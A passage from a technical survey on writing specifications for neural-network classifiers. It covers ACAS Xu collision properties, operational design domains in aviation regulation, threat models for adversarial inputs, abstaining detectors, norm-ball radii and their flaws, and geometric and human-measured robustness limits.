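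*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) extends the list to fifteen properties. One addition is much stricter than property 2, because it requires "clear of conflict" to get the best score in the same situation. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three verifiers settled all 186 combinations of a network and one of the original ten properties, with a limit of about two minutes for each. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47. For these networks, writing a good list of properties is now harder than checking them.

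### From single answers to collisions

The ten properties do not include a requirement that the aircraft never collide. Each property concerns a single answer, while a collision depends on a series of answers and on how the aircraft respond. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked for collisions directly. They made the task as easy as possible for the system by assuming perfect sensors, an ownship that follows every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

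Bak and Tran started from the near-collisions, in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart. They divided these into about 1.27 million groups and worked backwards one second at a time, keeping only the earlier positions from which the networks would have issued the advisory that led there. If a chain of these positions reached back to where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, and the system was not yet active, it was a complete path from a normal start to a near-collision. To keep the search finite, they rounded the inputs before passing them to the networks. They then replayed the resulting paths without rounding, using the original networks.

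The search usually took less than a minute to find near-collisions that also occurred in the original system. In one, a fast intruder approaches a slow ownship. The system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes within 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles), but by then it is too late. Bak and Tran used the input ranges from training, and they suggest extending the distance range so that the turn can begin earlier. The fault here seems to lie in the boundary of the legal set rather than in any answer inside it. In another case, the ownship is already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turns it back.

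After narrowing the legal set to ownship speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, Bak and Tran were able to prove that the version with rounded inputs never comes to a near-collision. But 1,000 feet per second is close to the speed of sound, so few unmanned aircraft could fly that fast. Bak and Tran found another near-collision in the original system at 964 feet per second.

Bak and Tran ran 150 million random simulations of encounters at equal altitude, and in every near-collision the ownship was flying at less than 453 feet per second. The backward search found a near-collision at 882 feet per second. A developer who relied on the simulations might have wrongly declared all ownship speeds above 500 feet per second safe.

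Ladner and colleagues also describe cersyve, a benchmark that covers a whole domain. It contains nine control tasks with two to six variables, and its input set includes every state within fixed bounds on those variables. The network in each task is a safety certificate, which marks some states as safe. Every state it marks as safe must satisfy the task's safety constraints, and from such a state the controlled system must move only to other states marked as safe. Nobody has to supply a correct answer for each state, because the equations of motion determine whether these conditions hold. In 2026, three tools settled all 12 cersyve problems, finding that the conditions held in six and failed in six. People still choose the bounds, and the guarantee depends on how accurate the equations are.

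### Documented operating conditions

For systems that use cameras, engineers describe the circumstances in which the system should work, because nobody can usefully write a range for each pixel of a photograph. The term for these circumstances in engineering standards is "operational design domain", an idea from the car industry. The document defining the domain lists parameters such as weather, location and time of day, along with the permitted range of each and how they depend on one another. The developer normally writes this document, and a regulator may have to accept it.

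Aviation regulators in Europe are building their rules for machine learning around such documents. In a paper for a 2026 meeting of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, write that current EASA guidelines require developers to demonstrate complete coverage of the operational design domain of the machine learning component. (For the proofs themselves there is an international standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2, on using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks.)

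The regulations are at an earlier stage. In November 2025, EASA published a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes the proposal as a generic framework and says EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply it to the separate branches of aviation.

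A developer who follows this guidance has to turn a description of the world into a requirement on a network. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on that step. The condition "daylight" shows why it is hard. We can define daylight precisely in terms of the world, for instance by requiring the sun to be above the horizon. But the classifier receives an array of pixel values, and a verifier needs a precondition on that array.

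A minimum average brightness is an unreliable test of whether a photograph was taken in daylight. A photograph of a floodlit stadium at night would pass, and so would a completely white image. A daytime photograph of a dark hedge, or of a road under a bridge, might fail. Many cameras also lengthen the exposure as the light fades, so a picture taken at dusk can be as bright on average as one taken at noon. Any other threshold on the pixels has similar problems, because pixel values depend on the light, the scene and the camera together.

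In symbols, let w be a complete state of the world and c(w) the image that the camera produces in it. The legal set is then

L = {c(w) : w meets the documented conditions}.

For ACAS Xu, the quantities in the document are the same as the network's inputs, so a range in the document is also a range on the inputs. For a camera, c includes everything that happens between the sun and the sensor, and nobody has a formula for it. Simulators and generative models can approximate c, but a proof based on them applies only to the approximation. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) narrows the gap between the document and the inputs by defining the operating conditions through parameters of the data, whereas developers of self-driving cars usually start from driving scenarios. That makes it easier to say what data to collect,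 but it still doesn't specify which arrays count as "daylight".

A condition that a verifier can't use may still be easy to enforce. For example, a system can use a clock and a position fix to calculate whether the sun is up, and switch the classifier off when it isn't. In the terms of Meyer's courier contract, the rest of the system then guarantees the precondition. The classifier's answers in daylight are still unverified.

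Complete coverage is also hard to demonstrate by testing. A document with ten parameters, each divided into ten bands, has ten billion combinations. Even one image for each would leave almost everything untested, because a single combination, such as noon on a clear day on a dry road, includes an enormous number of scenes. Developers may be tempted to test what is easy to vary in an image file. *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, warns that for a self-driving car, robustness to changes in image contrast is less meaningful than robustness to changes in the weather. It also calls for verification to cover all the operating conditions of the intended use. However, a document that lists operating conditions can only help with those its writers thought of. If they forgot smoke, full coverage of the list will not reveal the omission.

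### Human judges

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest to tell birds from bicycles, in which human judges would decide both which images were legal and how they should be labeled. An image was legal if a panel of judges unanimously agreed that it obviously showed a bird, or unanimously agreed that it obviously showed a bicycle. Everything else counted as "ambiguous / not obvious" and fell outside the task. This definition applies to any array of pixels, including those that no camera would produce.

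Defenders would enter a model that answered bird, bicycle or abstain, and they had to publish its code and weights. Attackers could then submit any image they liked and did not have to start from a test photograph. A model lost as soon as it gave the wrong class for a single image on which the judges agreed. Abstaining on an attacker's image was always safe, so to rule out models that abstained on everything, the organisers required each model to classify at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images correctly. The first model to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money. Before the contest, a warm-up would test models against three fixed attacks.

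These rules replace the requirement f(x) = h(x) with a weaker one. For every x in L, f(x) must be either h(x) or "abstain", and f(x) must equal h(x) on at least 80% of ordinary images. The weaker requirement suits applications where abstaining does little harm. A home assistant that isn't sure who should receive a message can ask the user, but a car at speed may have no safe way to abstain.

Brown and colleagues chose birds and bicycles because people can agree on the class of almost any image, while models already score perfectly on ordinary test images. People agree this easily on few other tasks. Non-experts would not have agreed on the horned viper in ImageNet, for example, so a snake classifier would need expert judges, and even they may disagree.

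The boundary also depends on the panel. Suppose each judge has a 98% chance of calling a certain photograph an obvious bird, and the judges decide independently. A panel of five will unanimously accept it 90% of the time, and a panel of twenty only 67% of the time. Larger panels make the legal set smaller, which helps the defender. A specification that relies on judges should therefore fix the number of judges and their instructions, and perhaps also how long they may look at each image.

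Judges can check only one image at a time, so defining the legal set this way cannot give a verifier its precondition. A classifier that went unbroken for ninety days would only have passed a test, and more skilled attackers might still find a mistake on day 91. The test would be far more demanding than a fixed test set, though, because attackers could study the model and choose any legal input.

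### What an attacker can submit

A security specification can start from the attacker's options. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) divides these options into five categories. In two, the attacker is given an input drawn from the ordinary data and changes it, while in the other three the attacker can start from any input.

| Category | Starting point | Limit on the result | Example |
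|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Given | People cannot tell it from the original | Pixel changes too faint to see |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Given | The content stays the same | A pirated stream of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Free | It looks or sounds like a real input | A voicemail that triggers a voice assistant |
| Content-constrained input | Free | It contains a certain kind of content | Malware that still does its damage |
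| Unconstrained input | Free | None | A voice command that nobody is there to hear |

Real attackers may change an input a great deal. In the boxing match example, they want to stream a pay-per-view fight without an automatic filter recognising it. Their viewers want them to succeed and will put up with cropping, a wide border or a recording of a television screen. Gilmer and colleagues note that pirates already use such tricks. Even shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can turn black pixels white along every sharp edge, so these copies lie far outside any small norm ball around the original. They still show the same fight, so the filter's legal set has to include them.

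More generally, the legal set must contain every input that has a correct class and that the attacker can submit. The bird-or-bicycle contest belongs in the fourth category, since attackers could send any image that clearly showed a bird or a bicycle. A security analyst usually chooses the legal set and writes it down as a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Most of the limits in the table rely on human judgement, so they don't lead to a formula either. Malware is a partial exception, because running the file can show whether it still works.

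The usual mistake is to assume a limit that the attacker has no reason to respect. The voicemail counts as a non-suspicious input only if someone is listening and the assistant doesn't read the command back aloud. Otherwise, the attacker can play any noise that works, so the set of legal inputs is larger. Gilmer and colleagues criticise papers on defences for requiring attackers to be stealthy without naming a situation in which they would have to be. They ask researchers who study a set of rules for security reasons to give at least one convincing situation where those rules apply.

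It also matters whether the attackers or the defender must move first. If attackers must commit to a method before the defender builds the model, their inputs come from a fixed distribution. The defender can then collect samples, train on them and estimate an error rate as usual. If the defender goes first, attackers can adapt to the finished model, so it has to be right on every input they can submit.

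### Inputs outside the legal set

Illegal inputs will eventually reach most classifiers. The specification can leave the behaviour on them undefined, require the classifier to abstain, or require the system to check each input at run time.

Leaving the classifier's behaviour on illegal inputs undefined is the easiest option to specify, and a proof doesn't have to cover those inputs. But the classifier still gives an answer for them, which may mislead whoever uses it. In the two-number network, the illegal pair (0.5, 0.5) scores further from the threshold than the legal pair (0.2, 0.1), so a user who treated that distance as confidence would trust the meaningless answer more. Undefined behaviour is therefore reasonable only if something else in the system keeps illegal inputs out.

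A specification can permit a classifier to abstain or require it to. The bird-or-bicycle rules permit abstaining on legal inputs and set no requirement for ambiguous ones. A stricter specification would require the classifier to abstain on every illegal input. This amounts to adding "no class" to the label rule, as the definitions in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) do. The classifier then has to find the boundary of the legal set exactly. For the two-number task, that takes a few comparisons with 0.3 and 0.7. For birds and bicycles, the classifier would have to predict whether every judge on a panel will agree, and it will sometimes be wrong on borderline images.

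Liu and colleagues propose a run-time check that needs no description of the legal set. They define the robustness radius of an input as the largest distance within which the network gives every other input the same class. In their experiments, inputs the network classified correctly had much larger radii than inputs it got wrong, whether or not an attacker had made them. Their check runs a verifier on each incoming input and rejects the input if its radius is below a threshold.

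Liu and colleagues tested this check on an MNIST network with 98.62% accuracy, using 100 inputs of each kind and a threshold of 0.01, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The check rejected 3% of the correctly classified images and 75% of the misclassified ones. It also rejected all the adversarial examples from two strong attacks, and 95% or 100% of those from the fast gradient sign method, depending on the size of the change. On a CIFAR-10 network with 73.66% accuracy, the radii hardly separated correct inputs from the fast gradient sign examples. Exact verification took 11 seconds per query even for a network of about 100 neurons, so they used a faster verifier that sometimes fails to prove a true property, which makes the check reject a few more good inputs than necessary.

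These rejection rates are probably too optimistic, because none of the attackers knew about the check. The two strong attacks look for the smallest change that produces an error, so they stop just past the point where the class changes, where the radius is bound to be tiny. An attacker who expected the check could move further into the wrong class's region. The fast gradient sign results support this, since larger changes produced larger radii and were harder to catch. Liu and colleagues also left out inputs with no correct class, such as random noise. The check could accept these inputs, because it measures how stable the answer is, and the answer can be stable even when the input is meaningless.

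Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a limit on how much the option to abstain can help against small changes. A detector is a classifier with that option. It is robust at distance ε around a reference input x if it classifies x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either gives the correct class or abstains. Tramèr showed how to turn any such detector into a classifier that never abstains and is correct on every input within ε/2 of x.

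The construction takes an altered input z within ε/2 of x and runs the detector on it. If the detector gives a class, the construction uses that class. If the detector abstains, the construction searches the inputs within ε/2 of z for one that the detector classifies, and uses that class instead. The search always finds one, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and the detector gives x a class. Any input it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector's answer for it must be correct.

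The reverse also holds. Suppose a classifier is correct everywhere within ε/2 of x, and we turn it into a detector by making it abstain on z whenever it gives a different class to some input within ε/2 of z. If z is within ε of x, the midpoint between them is within ε/2 of both. The classifier is correct at the midpoint because the midpoint is close enough to x. If the detector answers on z, it gives z the same class as the midpoint, so that answer is correct too. Ignoring computing time, the option to abstain therefore doubles the distance within which a classifier can avoid errors.

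Tramèr used the theorem to examine 14 published detectors. If the reported results were right, 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any researchers knew how to build. For example, a detector that handles 90% of CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255 implies a classifier that handles 90% at 4/255, but the best classifier at the time handled about 79%. Later attacks had completely broken many such detectors.

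The search in the first construction is far too slow for real networks, so a good detector might exist even where no practical classifier does. But Tramèr argues that nobody knows how to get more robust classifiers by using more computing time. The limit seems to be the amount of training data, and the construction needs no more data than the detector did. This is a good reason to doubt the published results, though it doesn't prove them wrong.

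Liu and colleagues' check is in effect the second construction with ε/2 = 0.01, so it comes with a guarantee that holds even against attackers who know about it. If the network classifies an image correctly and the image passes the check, any altered copy within 0.02 will either get the same class or be rejected. In the MNIST sample, this guarantee covers 97% of the correctly classified images. The fast gradient sign examples used changes of 0.05 and 0.1, which are too large for the guarantee to apply, so their high rejection rates are only an experimental result.

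Tramèr's theorem covers altered copies of inputs that have a correct class. Under the norm-ball assumption, these copies are also legal, so a detector that abstains on them leaves inputs that have a correct class unclassified. But a photograph of a cat sent to the bird-or-bicycle classifier need not be close to any image of a bird or bicycle, so the theorem neither guarantees that a detector will reject it nor shows that rejecting it is hard.

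## Choosing a neighbourhood around a known example

The data manifold has no precise definition, so developers usually fall back on the union of small regions around labelled examples that Cordeiro and colleagues describe. The developers' training data is a sample from the manifold, and they assume that an input almost identical to a known example belongs to the same class.

Let (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) be the reference inputs and their labels. The substitute for the legal set is

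L̂ = B(x₁, ε) ∪ … ∪ B(xₙ, ε), where B(xᵢ, ε) = {x : ‖x − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε},

and the requirement on the classifier becomes:

for every i and every x in B(xᵢ, ε), f(x) = yᵢ.

The requirement no longer contains the label rule h. The new formula agrees with the original only if h(x) = yᵢ for every x in B(xᵢ, ε), so it assumes the correct class is constant within each ball. That assumption is easy to overlook because the verifier's input doesn't include it.

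A large radius can make the specification contradict itself. If two reference inputs with different labels are no more than 2ε apart, the point halfway between them lies in both balls and would need two different classes. This seldom happens with the usual radii. According to *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), the distance between images of different classes is typically at least three to seven times ε. But the assumption can be wrong even without a contradiction, since a ball can contain images of another class when no reference input of that class is nearby.

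The union is also awkward to write down. In the first version of VNN-LIB, the standard language for verification queries, a ball around one small image takes a couple of thousand lines. Cordeiro and colleagues note that training sets can contain hundreds of millions of items. They describe two newer languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, in which the user writes the condition once and points to a file of examples.

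### Which examples

Balls around training images, the obvious reference inputs, may not contain even the test images. Geng and colleagues show an MNIST test image of a 1 and the training image closest to it. The network classifies an altered copy of that training image as an 8, although the copy is only 0.2 away in the L∞ norm. Any verified ball around the training image must therefore have a radius below 0.2, and the test image is further away than that. In their experiment, verified balls around the training images covered none of the MNIST test images.

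Most studies therefore draw the balls around test images. The proofs then cover those images, but the next batch may fall outside these balls, as the test images fell outside the earlier balls.

How researchers select the reference inputs affects what a percentage means. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark for two vision transformers, a type of network that is hard to verify, on CIFAR-10. Its designers discarded every test image for which an attack succeeded and every image that a simple verifier could handle, and kept 100 of the remaining images for each network. This selection is useful for comparing verifiers, but the share of those 100 images on which a tool proves robustness is a poor estimate of the share of all CIFAR-10 images on which the network is robust.

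Studies also commonly leave out images that the network misclassifies even when unaltered. The two transformers classify about 60% and 62% of unaltered images correctly. If a verifier proved 90% of the balls around the images that the first transformer classifies correctly, the proofs would cover about 54% of the test set.

### Which norm and which radius

Besides the L∞ norm, the L0 and L2 norms are common. The L0 norm counts the pixels that differ, and the L2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. An L0 ball permits any change to a few pixels, while an L∞ ball permits a small change to every pixel at once.

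L∞ is the usual choice in verification, partly for convenience. An L∞ ball gives each pixel lower and upper limits that are independent of the other pixels, and verifiers accept such limits directly.

Commonly used radii differ widely between datasets. They can be compared by the contrast they leave between a white digit (brightness 1) and a black background (brightness 0). Within an L∞ ball of radius ε, the background can brighten to ε and the digit can darken to 1 − ε, which reduces the contrast to 1 − 2ε.

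| Radius ε | Typical use | Background may reach | Digit may fall to | Contrast left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | CIFAR-10, verifying transformers | 0.004 | 0.996 | 99% |
| 4/255 | ImageNet, attacks | 0.016 | 0.984 | 97% |
| 8/255 | CIFAR-10, attacks | 0.031 | 0.969 | 94% |
| 0.1 | MNIST, small radius | 0.1 | 0.9 | 80% |
| 0.3 | MNIST, standard radius | 0.3 | 0.7 | 40% |
| 0.4 | MNIST, large radius | 0.4 | 0.6 | 20% |

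An attacker can change each pixel by a different amount. At ε = 0.3, they can draw a second digit on the background at brightness 0.3 while fading the first to 0.7, and most people would still see the first digit. At ε = 0.4, the two digits have brightness 0.4 and 0.6, and it is much less clear which one the image shows. At ε = 0.5, every ball contains the same uniformly grey image, so a specification with more than one class contradicts itself.

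These radii do not come from measurements of human vision. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that MNIST has the largest radii because it was the only vision task on which anyone had trained networks that resisted large changes. Benchmark designers may also adjust the radius to make the problems suitably difficult. In a power-grid benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, the designers set the size of the change by checking whether a standard attack could easily find a violation. Someone writing a specification should therefore check any radius taken from the literature against the application.

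### Harmless changes outside the ball

A small norm ball leaves out many changes that people barely notice, such as a sideways shift of one pixel. For a sharply drawn white digit on black, that shift produces an L∞ distance of 1, the largest possible. No useful radius can include the shifted digit, because at a radius of 0.5 the specification already requires conflicting labels for some images.

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measured how badly networks handle such changes. They allowed rotations of up to 30° in either direction and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 for ImageNet. They combined 31 angles with 25 shifts to make 775 versions of each test image, and counted the network as correct on an image only if it classified every version correctly.

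| Dataset | Unaltered images | One random change | Worst of 775 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |

Random rotations and shifts matter even without an attacker, because real cameras tilt and real objects are off-centre. Engstrom and colleagues checked whether the networks failed only because rotating or shifting the picture had cut off part of it. They repeated the test with a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet still fell sharply.

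Training a network to resist L∞ changes gave little or no protection against rotations and shifts. On MNIST, a network trained this way classified only 1.2% of images correctly under the worst rotation and shift, compared with 26.0% for the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 6.0% and 2.8%. Robustness in norm balls is therefore no reason to expect a network to classify rotated or shifted images correctly.

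Gradient attacks, which work well inside norm balls, are also a poor test here. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network was right on 62.7% of images after a 200-step gradient attack on the angle and shift, but on only 20.1% when Engstrom and colleagues tried ten random combinations and kept the worst. The network's error has many small peaks as the angle and shift vary, and an attack that climbs the nearest one often stops before it finds a mistake.

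Engstrom and colleagues then trained the networks on the worst of ten random transformations and took a vote over their predictions for several transformed copies of each input. Together, these steps raised accuracy under the worst of the 775 changes to 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. Their test also assumes that the correct class stays constant, because they chose ranges that they expected to preserve what an image looks like and did not ask people to label the transformed images.

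### Images of another class inside the ball

A ball that is too large contains images whose correct class has changed. Tramèr and colleagues call such an image an invariance adversarial example if the network still gives it the old class. More exactly, for a correctly classified input x, it is an input x* such that

‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x*) = f(x) and h(x*) ≠ h(x),

where x* must also have some correct class, so that a meaningless smudge does not count. An ordinary adversarial example is the reverse case, in which the network changes its answer although the correct class has stayed the same.

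Tramèr and colleagues looked for these images in MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched for the most similar training image of a different class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to decide how to alter the original within the permitted distance. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then each classified 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a class other than the original.

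| Permitted change | Made by | Share with a new class |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| L∞, ε = 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| L∞, ε = 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| L∞, ε = 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| L∞, ε = 0.4 | Hand | 88% |
| L0, about 26 pixels on average | Program | 55% |

If the 50 hand-altered digits are typical, the assumption of a constant label therefore fails for at least a quarter of the balls at MNIST's standard radius and for most balls at a radius of 0.4. The true fractions may be higher, because a more skilful editor might have changed the class of more digits.

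Tramèr and colleagues then examined a published network proven to give the recorded label throughout the ball of radius 0.4 around 87% of the test images. On the program's 100 images at that radius, the network gave the original label for 96% but agreed with the human labellers on only 63%. On the 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with the labellers on 12%.

The proof is mathematically correct. Suppose it shows that f(x) = 3 for every x in a ball, and people agree that one image in the ball is a 5. The proof then guarantees that the network will misclassify that image as a 3. If the 50 hand-altered digits are typical of the test set, about 87% of them lie in balls with such a proof, and 88% have a new class. At least 75% must therefore have both, and the network is certain to misclassify those digits. A network with no defences might classify some of them correctly.

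The researchers found roughly this when they compared networks on the images whose class had changed. At ε = 0.4, an ordinary network agreed with people on 51% of these images, while Binary-ABS, a network designed to resist L∞ changes, agreed on 8%. Networks trained with larger radii agreed with people less often, and even those trained with radii below 0.1 agreed less often than networks with no defence. The samples are small, but the pattern was the same for L0 changes.

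Test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because MNIST digits are centred, straightened and cleaned, so a network can do well on them with crude cues. The number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST and still works when every pixel changes by 0.4, though it is presumably almost useless for handwriting in general. Tramèr and colleagues found that adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data helped, but networks trained with large radii still did worse than the ordinary network.

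### Why no single radius is right

Let ε* be the distance from a reference input to the nearest image of another class. A ball around the input with a radius below ε* contains no images of the wrong class, but it leaves out any image of the right class that is further away than ε*. A ball large enough to include such an image also includes images of the wrong class. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple moves the image an L2 distance of 19, and so does adding random noise that people can hardly see.

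A perfect measure of distance would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding one is as hard as the original classification task. Such a measure would put every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. With one labelled example per class, it could then be used to classify any new image without error, and without a neural network, by choosing the class of the nearest example. An imperfect measure can still be useful, as long as the specification does not rely on it where it fails.

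The radii for colour photographs are much smaller than those for MNIST, but some are still large enough to change what an image shows. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a patterned shower curtain, another ImageNet class. On CIFAR-10, some researchers have tried to train networks to resist changes of 32/255, although changes that large can turn an image of one class into an image of another.

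Even 8/255, the standard radius for CIFAR-10, seems too large for some images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that correctly classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images after AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, had altered them. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 classified the 2,629 altered images that the network got wrong. The researchers called an image valid if at least two of these four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images. For 39% of those, the network and most of the people gave the same new label, which suggests that the image now showed another class. The rest showed nothing clearly and arguably have no correct class.

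The count of 727 could be too high or too low. Three researchers are a small panel, and they reported also misreading more than a tenth of the same images before the attack, so some of the ambiguity was already there. The count could be too low because nobody looked for class-changing images in the other 7,371 balls. The attack stopped fooling the network there, but a network can give the same answer while the correct class changes, as the MNIST results show.

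Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing invalid images from the benchmark, which raises their network's score to 79.49%. That makes the score fairer, but a specification needs a rule for new reference inputs too. One option is to choose a radius for each reference input. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) supports this, noting that a single unsuitable radius can make the most robust classifier differ from the most accurate one. Someone still has to find each radius, perhaps by asking people to label the most misleading images an attack can produce at several radii. This can show that a radius is too large, but it can't prove that a smaller one is safe.

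### Rotation ranges and boxes

A neighbourhood need not be a norm ball. If the harmless change is a rotation, the region can consist of the rotated copies themselves:

R(x) = {T(x, θ) : −30° ≤ θ ≤ 30°},

where T(x, θ) is the image x turned by the angle θ. This region has a single free quantity instead of one for each pixel, and its limits have a plain meaning. An engineer who knows how far a camera can tilt can set them directly.

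Trying angles one by one still does not verify the region. Engstrom and colleagues found that the angles at which a network fails are often scattered, with correct answers in between. Their test used steps of 2°, so a network that passed at 10° and 12° might fail at 11°.

According to *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024), a proof over all angles is harder than a proof over a norm ball because pixel values vary in a highly nonlinear way as the image turns. Each pixel of the rotated image takes its value from a point between pixels of the original, and that point's position depends on the sine and cosine of the angle. In *Certified geometric robustness* (2026), Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, who work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, deal with this by enclosing the region of rotated images in a simpler one. They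 want to verify networks that detect runways during landing.

For each pixel, their method calculates the true value at sample angles and fits one straight line below those values and another above them. The true value might cross a line between the samples, so the method moves each line outward by a margin based on how fast the value can change. The space between the lines then contains every rotated image, along with some images that no rotation can produce.

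If the verifier proves the property for this larger region, the property also holds for all the rotated images. If it finds a counterexample, that may be one of the extra images, so the property may still hold for the rotated ones. Dividing the range of angles into shorter intervals brings the lines closer together and leaves fewer extra images. Cohen and colleagues made the calculation up to 526 times faster than the method they built on, so they can use more intervals. The same approach works for shifts, scaling and shearing. Yang, Laurel and colleagues had earlier built a verifier fast enough to use during training, and applied it to a network for autonomous driving (*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, 2022).

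A region can also cover rotations and pixel noise together if it includes a small norm ball around every rotated copy. Engstrom and colleagues found that attacks combining the two reduce accuracy by roughly the sum of the separate losses, so proving robustness to each separately would not be enough. They regard the combination as a step towards the right notion of similarity. The effects of rain or a dirty lens have no formula as simple as the one for rotation, so some researchers learn the region for such changes from data.

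When the inputs are physical measurements, the natural region is a hyper-rectangle, a box with its own lower limit lⱼ and upper limit uⱼ for each input:

H(l, u) = {x : lⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ uⱼ for every j}.

An L∞ ball is the special case in which every side has length 2ε. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, argue that equal sides suit images better than other data, such as the inputs of control systems. The collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu shows why. With ε = 1, a ball would let the distance to the other aircraft vary by one foot and its direction by one radian, or about 57°. The first change is negligible, and the second can require a different turn. Rescaling the inputs removes the mismatch of units, but a ball still allows every rescaled input the same change. (For text, a ball around one sentence may contain no other valid sentence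 at all.)

A box can also hold some inputs fixed. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark from Collins Aerospace in which networks estimate the remaining life of aircraft components from sensor readings. Some of the benchmark's properties let 2 to 16 readings vary by 5% to 40% and keep the rest fixed. Engineers can compare these limits with the known error of each sensor, which is a better way to justify the size of the region than taking a radius from another study.

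### Limits measured on people

For photographs, the equivalent of a sensor's known error is the amount of change that people can tolerate. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) measures this amount and turns it into a requirement. Its principle is that a change which does not affect a person's decision should not affect the network's either.

Hu and colleagues began with 50 image transformations from two public collections and used a checklist of computer-vision hazards to find those that could matter for safety. They used eight in the experiment, including artificial frost, blur and loss of contrast. A transformation's settings don't reliably show its effect, because brightening may make a dark picture clearer and a bright one harder to read. They therefore defined a visual change score, Δᵥ, from existing formulas for image quality. The score is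 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture, and otherwise rises towards 1 as the picture loses information.

About 2,000 people took part online. They saw pictures for 200 milliseconds each and said whether they showed a car. For each transformation there were 1,000 pairs of an original and an altered picture, with five answers for every picture. The researchers sorted the pairs by Δᵥ and looked for the point at which people became significantly less accurate than on the originals, and the point at which they began to change their answers, whether or not the first answer had been right.

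| Transformation (ImageNet pictures) | Accuracy falls at Δᵥ | Answers change at Δᵥ |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

These thresholds gave two requirements. For frost, the first is that the network must be at least as accurate on pictures with Δᵥ up to 0.84 as on the originals. The second is that it must keep its original answer as often on pictures with Δᵥ up to 0.91 as on barely altered ones. A developer can check the second requirement on unlabelled pictures.

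Hu and colleagues tested 13 networks, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. The failures varied widely in size. On CIFAR-10 pictures with altered contrast, one network's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 91.3%. On ImageNet pictures with added noise, the widely used network ResNet50 fell only from 99.5% to 99.1%, a gap smaller than its standard deviation of 0.6 points. Even a network that lost no accuracy would usually fail this test, because passing requires an estimated loss clearly below zero, so the size of the gap is more informative than whether a network passes.

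The thresholds depend on the experiment as well as on human vision. With more participants, a smaller drop in accuracy would count as significant, so the permitted range would probably shrink. Showing each picture for longer might widen it.

Both requirements also concern averages over many pictures. People may recognise frosted cars as well as clear ones on average, even if frost has hidden the car in a few pictures. A test can check such a requirement within a margin of error. A verifier, however, needs a region in which every picture keeps its class, and a threshold on Δᵥ does not define one. The thresholds also depend on the kind of picture. For the blurrier CIFAR-10 pictures, accuracy under frost began to fall at 0.61 instead of 0.84, so a developer who changes the camera may have to repeat the experiment.

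## Describing realistic variation with simulators and generative models

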